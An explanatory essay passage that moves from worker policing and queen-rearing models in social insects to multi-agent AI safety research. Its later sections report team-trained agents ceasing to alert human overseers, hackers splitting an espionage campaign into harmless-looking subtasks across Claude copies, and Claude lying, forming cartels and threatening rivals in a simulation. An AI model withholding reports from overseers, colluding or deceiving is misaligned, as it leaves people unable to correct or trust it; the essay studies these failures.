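Relatedness is one reason for workers to police each other's egg-laying. If the queen has mated with ten males, a worker's average relatedness to her sisters is 0.3, so her relatedness to a sister's son is 0.15. Her relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25, so she gains when a brother replaces a nephew. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that biologists have given too little attention to a second reason, that egg-laying by workers can make the colony less productive. Policing can then be worthwhile even where relatedness does not favour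 it.

Effective policing also discourages attempts to escape the worker role. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) use this to explain why very few workers in many species try to reproduce and why young females usually do not try to become queens. On this account, much of the altruism in insect colonies is enforced. Kinship still matters, and *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* points to a strong association between monogamy and helping siblings in insects, birds and mammals.

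Bees show how letting individuals choose their own role can harm the group. In honeybees, workers control what the larvae eat, and only about 1 in 10,000 female larvae becomes a queen. In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, queens and workers grow up in cells of the same size, and each larva's own development determines its caste. About 10% become queens, far more than the colony can use, and workers kill most of them or drive them out.

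Ferreira, Alves and colleagues (2024), in *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models*, calculate the damage from a model of colony growth. The number of workers grows at a daily rate of

b × f × (1 − v) × (1 − g) − μ,

where b is the number of brood cells each worker builds per day, f is the share of the queen's eggs that are female, v is the share of her eggs that workers replace with their own, g is the share of female larvae that become queens, and μ is the death rate of workers. With the average values for *Melipona*, raising g from 0 to 10% slows the production of new colonies by 22%. At 45% the colony stops growing. Earlier models assumed that the loss was simply proportional to g and predicted that 14 to 20% of larvae would become queens. The new model predicts about 10%, close to the observed average of 8.4%.

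The comparison suggests that designers would waste less by controlling who enters a role than by removing the excess afterwards. It also shows that enforcement can support fair or unfair arrangements. Punishment kept contributions high in Avalon-M1's public goods game, but it could also keep one agent in the worst job.

### When a team stops reporting to people

A team can share its losses fairly and still ignore the people outside it. Zarov and colleagues tested how their team-trained model treated human overseers in three scenarios, running each one 30 times at every checkpoint. In the first, agents could take control away from a human committee. The second was the test with the doctored safety report. In the third, other agents pressed the model to join a cyberattack that would help with an evaluation.

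The agents almost always refused to do harm. None took control or joined the attack, and nearly all the engineers refused to sign. Their willingness to tell a human changed much more.

| Scenario | What was counted | Step 50 | In between | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | Runs with a report to the inspector or committee | 100% | At most 7% from step 100 | At most 7% |
| Doctored report | Engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190 | 53% |
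| Cyberattack | Runs with a report to the evaluations team | 77% | 20% at step 100, 0–3% from step 150 | 0% |

Reporting fell and did not recover in two of the scenarios. In the doctored-report scenario it recovered, and the difference between the first and last checkpoints could be due to chance. The agents still noticed the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluations team in 97 to 100% of runs up to step 180, although this fell to 70% at step 200.

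Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but their experiments do not isolate this cause. The explanation fits how a group reward works, because a report takes time from the team's task and mainly benefits people outside the team, and the reward does not count benefits to them. Reporting is then a sacrifice that the whole team makes for outsiders. The training deadlines could have had a similar effect by discouraging any message that did not advance the task. Training a model to work alone under the same deadlines would help to separate the two causes.

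The researchers plan to reward reports to outsiders in future training. Such a reward has to allow for false alarms. Suppose the team loses 1 point for the time each report takes, gains 10 if the report is correct and loses another 5 if it is false. Reporting then raises the expected reward when the chance of a real problem is above 40%. Without the reward for correct reports, reporting always lowers the expected reward. A poorly designed bonus could also teach agents to let a problem develop so that they can report it.

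### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Testing agents one at a time would miss some of these problems. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that a group can lack the safety properties its members have. In one of its examples, hackers used Anthropic's Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and passed them to other copies of Claude. A copy that would have refused the whole campaign could carry out its part.

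Failures can also spread. If each of eight agents independently had a 1% chance of starting something harmful, the chance that at least one did would be about 8%. Anderson expects failures to be correlated, because agents copy one another and often work in the same environment. When one agent starts something harmful, the others may join in instead of stopping it. He recommends always monitoring a group with a model that differs from those in it, ideally one from a different family.

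Anderson considers it an important open question how readily agents will drop their own task for one that a group assigns. The recruiters in the July 2026 incident depended on this readiness, and OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator contributed to it. But the alternatives also have drawbacks. Rewarding agents individually gives them a reason to exaggerate their work or hide it from teammates who might take the credit. Training them to resist manipulation by other agents can make them hostile. After Anthropic introduced such training, along with training on business tasks, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated vending-machine business. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of a later model, Opus 4.8.
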